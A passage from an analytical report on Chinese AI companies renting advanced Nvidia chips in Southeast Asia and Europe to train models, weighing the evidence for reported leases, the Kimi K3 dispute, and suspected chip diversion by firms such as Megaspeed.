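| 10 gigabits per second | 18 hours | 4 minutes |

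A transfer time of months therefore implies a connection of roughly 100 megabits per second or less, about the speed of an ordinary home line. A large internet company with its own international links would have little need to carry data in suitcases. The obstacle was getting the data out, since the results were small enough to send home overnight even on the slow line.

Before the trip, the company's engineers in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected large changes to be hard once the data had left the country. Mistakes would also have been expensive. If each of the 300 servers held eight chips, at the going price of about $2 per chip per hour, a day of idle time would have cost around $115,000.

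When the company first used the data centre, in July 2024, it rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors audited end users more strictly, the data centre asked it to switch to a Malaysian entity, which both sides thought would attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. Huang and Lin found these details in a corporate registry document, so this part of the story doesn't rest only on anonymous sources. The engineers also split the drives among four suitcases, instead of the one they had used the year before, to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs.

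This was an unusual case of concealed renting because the data centre knew who its customer was and suggested the disguise, which hid the customer from Nvidia and the server vendors. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 Caijing article on the growing risks of renting in Southeast Asia, lists practices that would break US law, although remote renting usually does not. They include using an offshore shell company and false documents to deceive the provider, which may not apply here because the provider knew about the disguise. Huang and Lin conclude only that the layers of intermediaries make it hard to tell whether anyone is breaking US rules.

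No chips crossed a border. People in the industry told Huang and Lin that smuggling hardware into China had become harder in the preceding months, partly because of US pressure. They said this was pushing companies to take their data to the chips instead.

### Train abroad, infer at home

Several people in the data-centre business told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies had settled on *waixun neitui*, "train abroad, infer at home". The companies train their models on rented foreign clusters and serve Chinese users from data centres in China.

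Distance is not a major obstacle to training abroad. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, and Shanghai is about 4,400 kilometres from Jakarta, so a message and its reply take at least 44 milliseconds, and longer in practice because cables do not run straight. This delay, called latency, would severely slow training if it occurred between the chips, but in a dedicated lease the chips are all in one place. Only the engineers' commands and the progress reports travel between China and the cluster, and the delay matters little for those.

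Latency is also a weak reason to move inference back to China. A chatbot's user would hardly notice an extra tenth of a second before an answer that takes several seconds to appear. The delay matters more for live speech, or for an AI agent that makes hundreds of short requests in a row.

Chip supply is a better explanation. Experts told Caijing that China has plenty of low-end and mid-range computing power but is persistently short of the high-end kind needed to train very large models. The country's computing centres have spare room, having filled an average of 71.4% of their rack space by the end of June 2026, according to the Chinese industry ministry. Chinese-made processors can do much of the work of inference, which is less demanding than training. Chinese law also restricts sending personal data abroad, which is another reason to keep users' conversations in the country. Exporting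 training data raises fewer such problems if the developer removes personal details first.

The slogan describes a tendency, and companies also use plenty of overseas capacity for other purposes. Chen Jingwei, a data-centre expert, told Yicai Global that Chinese internet companies have also built capacity in Southeast Asia to serve online shoppers there. Running inference in the region keeps it close to those users.

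### Why Southeast Asia, and why Johor

Most of the reported leases are in Southeast Asia, though Chinese developers have also rented in Australia and Japan, and some in the industry expected the Middle East to grow as a destination. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, writes that land, electricity and governments eager to do business with both Washington and Beijing were among the things that drew American and Chinese companies to the region. An academic at the National University of Singapore also cites good fibre connections and a position between the large markets of North and South Asia (Fortune, 2026). The Sahabat executive claimed in the Intelligent CIO interview that Indonesia had surplus energy at very competitive prices for the region, though the company earns money by attracting such customers.

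Malaysia is close enough to China for engineers to visit and is in the same time zone as Beijing. Several governments in the region introduced policies to support data centres once Chinese demand became clear, according to Yicai Global.

Until November 2026, a company without a Chinese parent could bring advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Singapore without a US licence. In its last days, the Biden administration had proposed limits on how many chips each country could buy, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap them. A Chinese developer could also lawfully rent from a data centre in the United States, but Tan suspects that most prefer not to because the US government can more easily collect intelligence on what they do there.

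Data-centre capacity has grown fastest in the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore. Singapore was long the region's main data-centre location, but it stopped new developments between 2019 and 2022 over worries about energy, water and land, according to the AFP report in Newswav's *Where AI lives*. Operators that wanted to stay near Singapore's customers and cables could build in Johor instead. Johor's contracted capacity rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300 megawatts by August 2026, according to figures from the research firm Structure Research cited by Caijing.

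Fortune reported in April 2025 that Johor could overtake Northern Virginia as the world's largest data-centre corridor within five years if it kept up its pace. One operator, Princeton Digital Group, had opened the first part of a $1.5 billion, 150-megawatt campus and was planning another of 200 megawatts. In March and April 2025, Malaysia imported $3.4 billion worth of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan, more than in the whole of 2024, according to Taiwanese trade figures that Huang and Lin cite.

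Contracted capacity is what customers have signed for, which can include unfinished halls. It also covers many customers besides Chinese AI developers. Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle have all announced large investments in Johor. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes American and Chinese companies putting billions of dollars into Malaysian data centres and straining local resources.

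Since November 2026, chips bound for Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Singapore have needed a US licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. People familiar with INF's plans told the Journal that it had planned to expand into Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore. A second cluster like the one in Jakarta, whose chips total about 92 million TPP, would also exceed the new limit of 12 million TPP on capacity for Chinese companies.

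### Why rent when China can import some chips

A Chinese company can now try to buy the H200 for use in China, because BIS reviews licence applications for it case by case. But an application may fail, and a developer planning a training run needs to know when its chips will arrive. Renting an existing cluster avoids that uncertainty, and the developer doesn't have to pay for the hardware upfront.

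Beijing is the other obstacle. Fortune (2025) reported in September that officials had been urging Chinese firms to give up Nvidia's chips, above all firms with close government ties. Tan writes that Beijing has since required technology companies to adopt more Chinese-made processors and responded coolly to Washington's offer of the H200, and that it was reportedly considering its own import restrictions. Renting capacity in Malaysia involves no import into China, so a developer can use Nvidia chips there while filling its data centres at home with Chinese ones. To prevent this, Beijing would have to regulate what companies rent abroad as well as what they import.

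The case-by-case review covers the H200 but not Blackwell chips or Rubin, Nvidia's more powerful next generation. The H200 is an old design, no faster than an H100. A megawatt of GB200s, which use Blackwell chips, does about 1.7 times as much 8-bit work as a megawatt of H100s. A developer that wants to train on the chips its American competitors use has to find them outside China.

Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, similarly attributes the dominance of Chinese companies in Southeast Asia's rental market to their need for computing power to compete with US developers and to the export controls that keep the best chips out of China. Demand was still rising just before the new US rule. On 12 November 2026, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that some Chinese companies had contacted overseas data-centre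 operators to reserve Nvidia capacity because they feared Washington was about to restrict it. A major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to do the same, and smaller AI laboratories were considering approaching large providers in Southeast Asia.

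## Reported deals and training runs, and how good the evidence is

Leases are documented in contracts, invoices and sometimes a supplier's accounts. It is harder to establish where a model was trained, because its weights don't reveal where the chips were and the operator may know only that its servers were busy. The developer's own staff have little reason to discuss it under their own names. Most of the public record is therefore about capacity, and claims about where a particular model was trained rest largely on unnamed sources.

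### Alibaba and ByteDance in Southeast Asia

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which makes Doubao, were training their latest large language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. Its sources were two people with direct knowledge of the matter, according to the Irish Times reprint, *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. They said offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. A Singapore-based operator called the practice "all legally compliant".

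This is a rare case of a major newspaper stating directly that named Chinese companies trained models on rented foreign chips. But the article does not give the number of chips or name the supplier or data centre. Qwen and Doubao are families with many versions, and "training" could mean building a flagship model from scratch or adapting an existing one. The article describes Singapore and Malaysia as the centres of a boom fed by Chinese demand, but it does not say that either company trained its models in those countries. It is therefore weak evidence for any specific ByteDance cluster in Malaysia.

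The sources made an exception for DeepSeek, which they said trains in China on a large stock of Nvidia chips from before the bans, with Huawei engineers stationed at its headquarters. This makes their account more believable, because people passing on a general impression of the industry would probably not have drawn that distinction. Industry insiders also said that training to customise a model on a Chinese client's own data stays in China because of the country's limits on exporting data.

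Alibaba and ByteDance also use Southeast Asian data centres to sell cloud services to customers outside China, so an Alibaba lease in Johor would not show whether the chips were training Qwen or serving a retailer in Jakarta. Neither company answered the newspaper's questions, and Nvidia declined to comment.

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers vacancies at six Chinese AI companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. Moonshot was hiring people to procure cloud capacity and data centres, but none of the vacancies mentioned foreign clouds. Wu and colleagues guess that Chinese developers often run inference on domestic chips but rarely use them for the first and largest stage of training a big model. If that is right, the largest runs still need Nvidia chips, which may be in China or abroad.

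### ByteDance's cluster in Norway

Company filings provide the best evidence of a large lease. Nscale, a London neocloud that split off from a bitcoin-mining company in May 2024, applied in mid-September 2026 to list its shares in New York, according to 凤凰网's *被黄仁勋看中，曾辍学挖矿的他，拿下3000亿AI算力大单，把公司估值做到2300亿* (2026). Companies that sell shares to the US public must tell investors if they depend heavily on one customer. A document supporting Nscale's application listed Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, as a significant customer. Spring supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*.

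Nscale did not name ByteDance in its listing documents. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Financial Times identified ByteDance and put the cluster at 2,304 B200 chips in Norway. *Tiktok-eier utnytter smutthull ved Nscales datasenter i Norge* (Seglsten, 2026) places the chips at Nscale's data centre in Glomfjord.

The revenue figure matters more than the number of chips because it shows that a ByteDance company was already a paying customer in 2025. It doesn't show what ByteDance used the chips for. They could have run TikTok's video recommendations, which also use large numbers of GPUs, and Norway is a sensible place from which to serve European users. Nothing in the reports suggests that Spring hid its parent from Nscale, so it appears to have rented openly, even though the prospectus didn't name the parent.

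The match with the 2,304 chips in INF Tech's Jakarta cluster is probably a coincidence, since 2,304 chips fill exactly 32 racks of 72 or 288 servers of eight.

### Tencent, and Nscale's $3 billion

On 1 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nscale had about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers. The figure comes from unnamed sources, so AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) labels the story "Rumor", a category it uses for credible outlets' reports based on such sources. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) omits that caveat and presents the agreements as fact.

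EconoTimes reports that Tencent plans to lease about 6,000 GB300 chips at Nscale's site in Indonesia, that ByteDance leases capacity in Iceland and Norway, and that Nscale has discussed a deal with Alibaba but not completed one. Faisal (2026) writes in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* that Bloomberg had already reported on 19 November that ByteDance was using Nvidia chips at Nscale's data centres in both countries. The two newsrooms agree about ByteDance in Iceland, but they may have spoken to the same people.

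Tencent's chips probably account for a minority of the $3 billion. Suppose it takes all 6,000 for five years at $3.68 an hour, the price of a B200 in SemiAnalysis' index for April 2026:

6,000 chips × 43,800 hours × $3.68 ≈ $970 million

Tencent's lease could account for the whole sum only if the price were over $11 an hour. If the total is right, roughly $2 billion must come from other leases, presumably mostly ByteDance's. On the same assumptions, that would pay for about 12,000 more chips, several times the number reported in Norway.

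Chinese customers matter less to Nscale than the 2025 accounts suggest. 凤凰网 reports that the company told potential investors it had contracts worth about $103.4 billion, including one with Anthropic for up to $45 billion. Leases worth $3 billion would be about 3% of the total. Nvidia has committed $1 billion to Nscale's latest funding round, but that does not establish what Nvidia knew about Nscale's tenants.

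Tencent's other reported deal is larger. Tan cites a news report of a $1.2 billion arrangement with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200s. That would be about $3.04 per chip-hour over a three-year contract, or $1.83 over five years. The first price is close to what a large customer might have paid at the time and the second looks cheap, so the reported price and quantity fit together best if the term was nearer three years. This deal, too, is evidence of capacity. Tan does not say whether the chips serve Tencent's language models, cloud business, games or advertising systems.

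### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. Anyone can download its weights, which consist of 2.8 trillion numbers called parameters. On several benchmarks, it came close to the best American models then on sale.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of building K3 partly by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another, in this case Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He also made an accusation about chips, writing that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", as quoted by Quartz (2026).

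The sentence about chips contains two separate claims. An unlicensed sale of GB300 servers to Moonshot, a Beijing company, would have broken US rules, but renting another company's GB300s in Thailand was lawful under the usual reading of those rules at the time. Kratsios also used the word "likely" when describing the purpose, and referred to Moonshot's models in general.

The story lost much of that precision as it spread. The headline of *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a reprint of an article from the technology site The Next Web, presents the use of the chips for K3 as fact. Caijing dropped the word "likely". The Thai newspaper Thairath, in *U.S. Accuses Chinese Startup Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic’s AI Model Technology* (2026), combined the two claims into one, that Moonshot possessed the servers and used them in Thailand.

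#### What evidence the White House offered

Press accounts of the post do not identify the owner of the Thai chips, the number of chips or any dates, and they cite no document. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the supplier only as an unnamed party in Thailand. It also reports, citing Bloomberg, that Kratsios had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department. BIS, an agency of that department, would have to establish any breach of the export rules.

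The distillation charge had the same weakness. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3. US officials may have intelligence they cannot publish, so the lack of public evidence doesn't refute either charge. But outsiders have to take the word of one official whose government has an interest in the answer.

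A BIS spokesperson confirmed to The Information that the agency was formally investigating whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot were using advanced US chips. An administration official described talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List as preliminary. BIS also began a wider review of Chinese companies' access to chips abroad. The investigation suggests that officials take the accusation seriously, but it adds no evidence until BIS reports its findings.

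#### The replies

Moonshot did not answer the request for comment described in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, but one of its employees, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically on X. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes him as saying that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Anthropic's announcement dates the launch of Fable 5 to 9 June, about five weeks before K3. Five weeks is still short for training a model from scratch, though a developer could train on another model's answers in the last stages. The argument has no bearing on the chips, which Moonshot could have been renting for months before Fable appeared.

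Nvidia also did not respond to the same request for comment. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the remedy was to embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*. His argument is about policy and does not show whether Nvidia knew of GB300s in Thailand that had a Chinese user.

Chinese officials responded three times, but none of the responses specifically addressed the Nvidia chips. A spokesperson for the embassy in Washington called the accusations "completely baseless", according to Thairath, a denial broad enough to cover the chips. The day after Kratsios's post, Lin Jian of the Foreign Ministry said that China opposed turning technology and trade into political tools, according to a statement reproduced by Caijing. The longest response came from China's Ministry of Commerce on 27 July (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's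 Question*, 2026). The ministry said the accusations of distillation lacked evidence and legal backing, pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases, and said US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. It did not mention Nvidia chips or Thailand.

The Thai government could perhaps have settled part of the question by identifying the data centre or denying that it existed. Thairath's article of 23 July quotes American officials, Anthropic and the Chinese embassy, but no Thai official. This is weak evidence that the government did not comment, since a ministry could have done so later or elsewhere.

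#### Two other accounts of where K3 came from

Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors. Several sources said the agreement was for H200s. According to The Next Web, Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the arrangement, and would not say which chips were involved. The location of the chips is also unclear. Chinese cloud companies have sometimes rented restricted chips from foreign owners abroad and leased the capacity to customers in China, so the chips Alibaba supplied could be in a data centre in a third country.

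The same report contains the best support for part of Kratsios's claim. A person familiar with Moonshot confirmed that the company had a channel to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia. The person did not say whether Moonshot rented or bought the chips, and the legal question depends on that.

Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* summarises a different account, published by The Information. People with knowledge of the matter said Moonshot had used Blackwell chips belonging to two Chinese companies, in those companies' own data centres. Neither company had enough chips, so Moonshot had to work out how to connect eight-chip servers across several sites. Moonshot reportedly used H20s for inference, and ran so short of them after the launch that new subscribers had to join a waiting list.

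These accounts are partly compatible, since a developer may use one cluster for the main training run and others for experiments or reinforcement learning, where slow links between sites do less harm. But some details don't fit well. A company with 20,000 linked H200s would have had less need to connect small servers in different buildings. And GB300s normally come in racks of 72, so the eight-chip servers The Information reported probably used a different Blackwell model from the one Kratsios named.

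The accounts also have different implications for export controls. If Moonshot used another company's GB300s in Thailand, it was renting, whereas if it used Blackwells in China, somebody had almost certainly diverted them there. In Bloomberg's version, the implications depend on the type of chip, its location and how Alibaba obtained it, and Alibaba has declined to say what type it was. The public evidence is too thin to establish where Moonshot trained K3, and the claim that it did so in Thailand has the least detail to support it.

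### Contracts for capacity and proof of training

Each row in the table below describes one reported arrangement. "Unnamed people" means that a news organisation vouches for its sources but readers cannot check them.

| Reported | Tenant and supplier | Place | Chips and value | Model said to be trained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Alibaba and ByteDance, from owners outside China | Southeast Asia | Not given | "Latest" language models, versions not given | Two unnamed people, in The Irish Times |
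| By May 2026 | Tencent, from a Japanese provider | Not given | 15,000 B200s, $1.2 billion | None | News report cited by Tan |
| July 2026 | Moonshot, from an unnamed party | Thailand | GB300s, number not given | Moonshot's models, "likely" | Named official, in Quartz |
| Summer 2026 | Moonshot, from Alibaba | Unclear | 20,000 Nvidia chips, type disputed | Kimi K3 | Unnamed people, in The Next Web |
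| July 2026 | Moonshot, from two Chinese companies | The companies' own data centres | Blackwells, number not given | Kimi K3 | Unnamed people, in Tom's Hardware |
| Sept 2026 | ByteDance, from Nscale | Glomfjord, Norway | 2,304 B200s, 73% of Nscale's 2025 revenue | None | Company filings and press, in Morales |
| Nov and Dec 2026 | ByteDance, from Nscale | Iceland | Number not given, part of about $3 billion | None | Press reports, in Faisal and EconoTimes |
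| Dec 2026 | Tencent, from Nscale | Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300s, part of about $3 billion | None | Unnamed people, in AIAIAI.FYI |

The rows for Tencent and for ByteDance in Norway have the most exact figures for chips and money, but they list no model. The rows that list Kimi K3 give conflicting hardware details. This is roughly to be expected, because a supplier can disclose or leak the details of a sale, but only the tenant knows which model it trained.

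A fully documented training run in a third country would connect a named developer, a named model, an identified cluster, and a document or a person willing to be quoted. None of the cases here has all four. The evidence for INF Tech's contract comes close, since Indosat's chief executive spoke about it openly, but the November 2025 reports describe a cluster still being prepared for training.

Huang and Lin give the most convincing account of a completed run, in which engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia, but they name neither the developer nor the model. The Financial Times reported on training abroad by Alibaba and ByteDance but did not identify a cluster. That makes two reasonably supported reports of training abroad, both missing important details, plus the White House's claim about Thailand.

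Training abroad is probably not rare. Companies pay for tens of thousands of linked Blackwell chips, and the most obvious reason to insist on a single fast cluster is training. This inference is good for the trade as a whole but much weaker for a particular lease, especially one held by ByteDance or Tencent, which have many other uses for the same machines.

### What such a cluster could train in three months

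If the tenants did use these clusters for training, the formula from the first section gives the size of the run. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. At 30% of peak, Tencent's 15,000 chips would perform in 90 days:

15,000 × 4.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

The other totals are based on the same assumptions. A GB300 is about as fast as a GB200 at 8-bit computation, and Epoch AI rates the GB200 at 2.53 H100e.

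| Cluster | Capacity in H100e | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance in Norway, 2,304 B200s | 5,200 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent in Indonesia, 6,000 GB300s | 15,200 | 7.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Moonshot via Alibaba, 20,000 chips, if H200s | 20,000 | 9.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent via a Japanese provider, 15,000 B200s | 34,100 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

To turn operations into a model, researchers use a rule of thumb. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of text, two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how the weights should change:

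operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A traditional guideline for making the best use of a fixed amount of compute is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that guideline, ByteDance's Norwegian cluster could train a model of about 450 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens in three months. Tencent's larger cluster could train one of about 1.1 trillion parameters on 23 trillion tokens.

Many recent models need far less computation than their size suggests because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. For example, a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens would need 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or about two weeks on the Norwegian cluster. K3's total of 2.8 trillion parameters is therefore a poor guide to how many chips Moonshot needed, which depends on how many parameters the model uses per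 token and how much text it was trained on.

These totals are upper limits. They assume that the tenant uses all the chips for one job for 90 days, and that the 15,000 B200s are in one place or have very fast links between them. Training with 16-bit numbers would halve the totals. Developers also use much of their capacity for experiments and failed runs.

Even at half the figure, Tencent's 15,000 chips could do almost as much computation in three months as the cluster Moonshot reportedly used to train K3. Chinese companies have therefore contracted for enough capacity abroad to train a model comparable to K3, though they may or may not have used it for that.

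### How the cases came to light

Journalists uncovered seven of the eight arrangements in the first table. Company filings support only one of these, the Norwegian lease. Four rest mainly on unnamed sources. The other two, Tencent's Japanese deal and ByteDance's lease in Iceland, come from press reports that other writers repeat without making clear what the original reports were based on. A White House official disclosed the eighth arrangement, which has the fewest details.

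Some of the smaller cases from earlier sections rest on better evidence, such as public tenders, a registry document or a named executive. No Chinese developer in these cases announced that it had rented restricted chips abroad, and none of the cases began with a published finding by BIS. The official investigations of Megaspeed concern the possible diversion of the chips, not their rental.

| How the case became public | Cases |
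|---|---|
| Journalists, mainly from unnamed people | Alibaba and ByteDance in Southeast Asia; Tencent in Indonesia; Moonshot via Alibaba; Moonshot via two Chinese companies |
| Journalists, with a named executive or a registry document | INF Tech in Jakarta; the hard-drive company in Malaysia |
| Journalists, from company filings | ByteDance in Norway |
| Journalists, from public tenders | 11 state-linked Chinese buyers |
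| Press reports known mainly through later retellings | Tencent via a Japanese provider; ByteDance in Iceland |
| A government official | Moonshot in Thailand |

The list is a poor sample of the trade. Chinese universities appear in it because they have to publish tenders, and ByteDance's Norwegian lease appears because its supplier wanted to sell shares in New York. Tenants that bring in a large share of a supplier's revenue are also more likely to be disclosed. Nscale named Spring in its papers because Spring brought in 73% of the revenue, and it probably would not have mentioned a tenant that brought in 3%.

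## Cloud companies suspected of sending chips on to China

US investigators suspect that some cloud companies sent their chips on to China without a licence, whereas the chips in the leases described so far stayed where their owners had installed them. From outside, a lawful cloud company and a smuggling front look much alike at first. Each is based outside China, orders thousands of GPUs for delivery to a country such as Malaysia, and keeps its customer list private. Some servers reach data centres through intermediaries (Fortune, 2025), so the server maker may never deal with the final buyer.

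Having Chinese customers is weak evidence that a cloud company is sending chips on to China, since a lawful one may have hardly any other customers. A company with a working data centre could still rent out half its chips and sell the rest. What happens after delivery is better evidence. A company that really rents out GPUs needs buildings, electricity and engineers in proportion to what it buys, and an inspector who returns a year later should find the same machines. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled servers can fetch 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price in China, so the temptation to sell is considerable.

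### Megaspeed's owners and purchases

Megaspeed was once the Singapore operation of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company partly owned by China's central government and several local governments. 7Road split it off in 2023, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), an investigation based on shipping records, site visits in four countries and more than 30 interviews. On paper, Megaspeed belongs to a shell company owned by its Singaporean director, James Tan. At the shell company's address, reporters found an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach him. Alice Huang, the executive who dealt with Nvidia and who is not related to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, previously ran a Shanghai fund that invested in 7Road.

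If Megaspeed was Chinese-controlled, unlicensed sales to it would have broken US rules even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia. Nvidia's compliance team concluded that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks, said only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

The chips began to arrive in June 2024, when Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, imported $25.4 million worth of servers in one shipment. More than 200 shipments followed over the next year, bringing the total to nearly $2 billion. Most came from Aivres, the Californian server maker that also supplied INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta.

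Bloomberg later used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records to reach a much larger total of at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. It contained 136,000 GPUs, more than half of them Blackwells. Megaspeed bought most of its processors in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for the region was due to start, according to a summary of Bloomberg's report, *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. A lawful operator would have had as much reason as a smuggler to buy before that date. Megaspeed also leased capacity at many of its sites to a large and well-known Chinese tenant, Alibaba.

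### Boxes, inspections and a gap of 50,000 chips

In September 2024 a BIS official visited a Malaysian data centre that Megaspeed was using. Three people familiar with the inspection told The New York Times that Nvidia equipment there was still in boxes. The equipment could have been awaiting either installation or shipment elsewhere, so the visit raised a suspicion without confirming it. The newspaper reported that US officials suspected some chips had gone on to China but had no conclusive evidence. Within days of the report, Senator Cotton's office (2025) called the matter "yet another case of diversion" in a letter to the commerce secretary.

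The US Commerce Department and Department of Justice (2026) described the investigation in a joint statement. Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

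Nvidia did not mention the "no sell" list when it replied to the press that autumn. In October 2025 it told the Times that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, but did not say why. It also said that a visit that week had found no diversion. It described Megaspeed as "a small commercial cloud", which is hard to reconcile with imports of 136,000 GPUs, more than half the number at xAI's Colossus site in June 2025. If Nvidia's staff did see a small cloud, they had good reason to ask where the rest of the hardware was.

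Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs across Megaspeed's sites, according to a Bloomberg passage quoted by Epoch AI. That leaves 50,000 of the 136,000 imported chips unaccounted for, worth about $1.7 billion at the average import price. Bloomberg also reported that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres, which is hard to reconcile with the larger count. If more than half of the imported chips were Blackwells, fewer than 68,000 were older models, so the 86,000 must include at least 18,000 Blackwells. Perhaps the larger count also covered warehouses, or came from different visits.

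The most obvious innocent explanation is that chips were in storage. Megaspeed would have needed around 240 megawatts to run everything it had imported, assuming an even split between H100-class chips and Blackwells. Data halls of that size take time to build, and Megaspeed had bought its chips in a rush. Nvidia said that it had inspected separate warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China, but it declined to say whether the stored chips accounted for the difference. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later, it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again.

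Bloomberg also found a Chinese company that used Megaspeed's branding and advertised jobs near a site in Shanghai for people to work on restricted Nvidia GPUs. The GPUs might have been in Shanghai, but engineers there could also have been working remotely on machines in Malaysia.

Megaspeed has consistently denied wrongdoing. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company said on 12 November 2026 that it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. A full count, matched by serial number to the import records, would answer the main question. It would be more convincing if someone other than Megaspeed's own lawyers checked it.

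### Singapore's inquiry and the blacklisting of November 2026

Singaporean police detained Alice Huang for questioning, restricted her travel and later released her. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November 2026 that there had been "no basis for further prosecution" of her, but that the inquiry into Megaspeed continued, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Singapore is investigating whether the company broke Singaporean law, for example by making false declarations. A company could comply with Singaporean law and still violate US export rules.

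Megaspeed became widely known that month when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after allegations about his private life, including an alleged relationship with Alice Huang, whom some accuse of ties to Beijing. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. A relationship would not show where any chip went, but it would weaken Nvidia's assurances about Megaspeed, because Nvidia had cleared the company as a customer and then inspected it.

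On the day of the reinstatement, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, which largely cuts them off from US technology. BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say diversion had taken place. Neither BIS nor the Justice Department has published evidence that a particular Megaspeed chip reached China, and no criminal charges against the company had been reported by 24 November.

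One of the other companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to Reuters. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to pursue all legal avenues. The two trades can overlap closely. Alibaba rents chips in Southeast Asia, and BIS now treats one of its companies there as a diversion risk.

### The buyer in the Super Micro case

In March 2026, prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, on charges that he masterminded a scheme to send $2.5 billion worth of its servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. The indictment identifies the buyer only as "Company-1". Epoch AI considers it a different company from Megaspeed, whose reported suppliers were Aivres and Nvidia.

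The indictment alleges that Company-1 bought far more servers than it could store or use, and sent most of them to China through a network of brokers. These brokers dealt in the servers themselves, unlike compute brokers, who sell time on them. The servers sold to Company-1 were worth $2.5 billion in total, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, from April and May 2025.

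Liaw had pleaded not guilty by the time Fortune (2026) reported on the case in May. Prosecutors had not charged Super Micro itself. The company was conducting an internal investigation and had received a second subpoena from the US securities regulator.

The cases that have gone further are much smaller. In a plea deal involving a company called Hao Global, 1,776 H100s were believed to have reached China. The Department of Justice said in its November statement that seventeen defendants had been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers.

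### Estimating how much smuggling goes unseen

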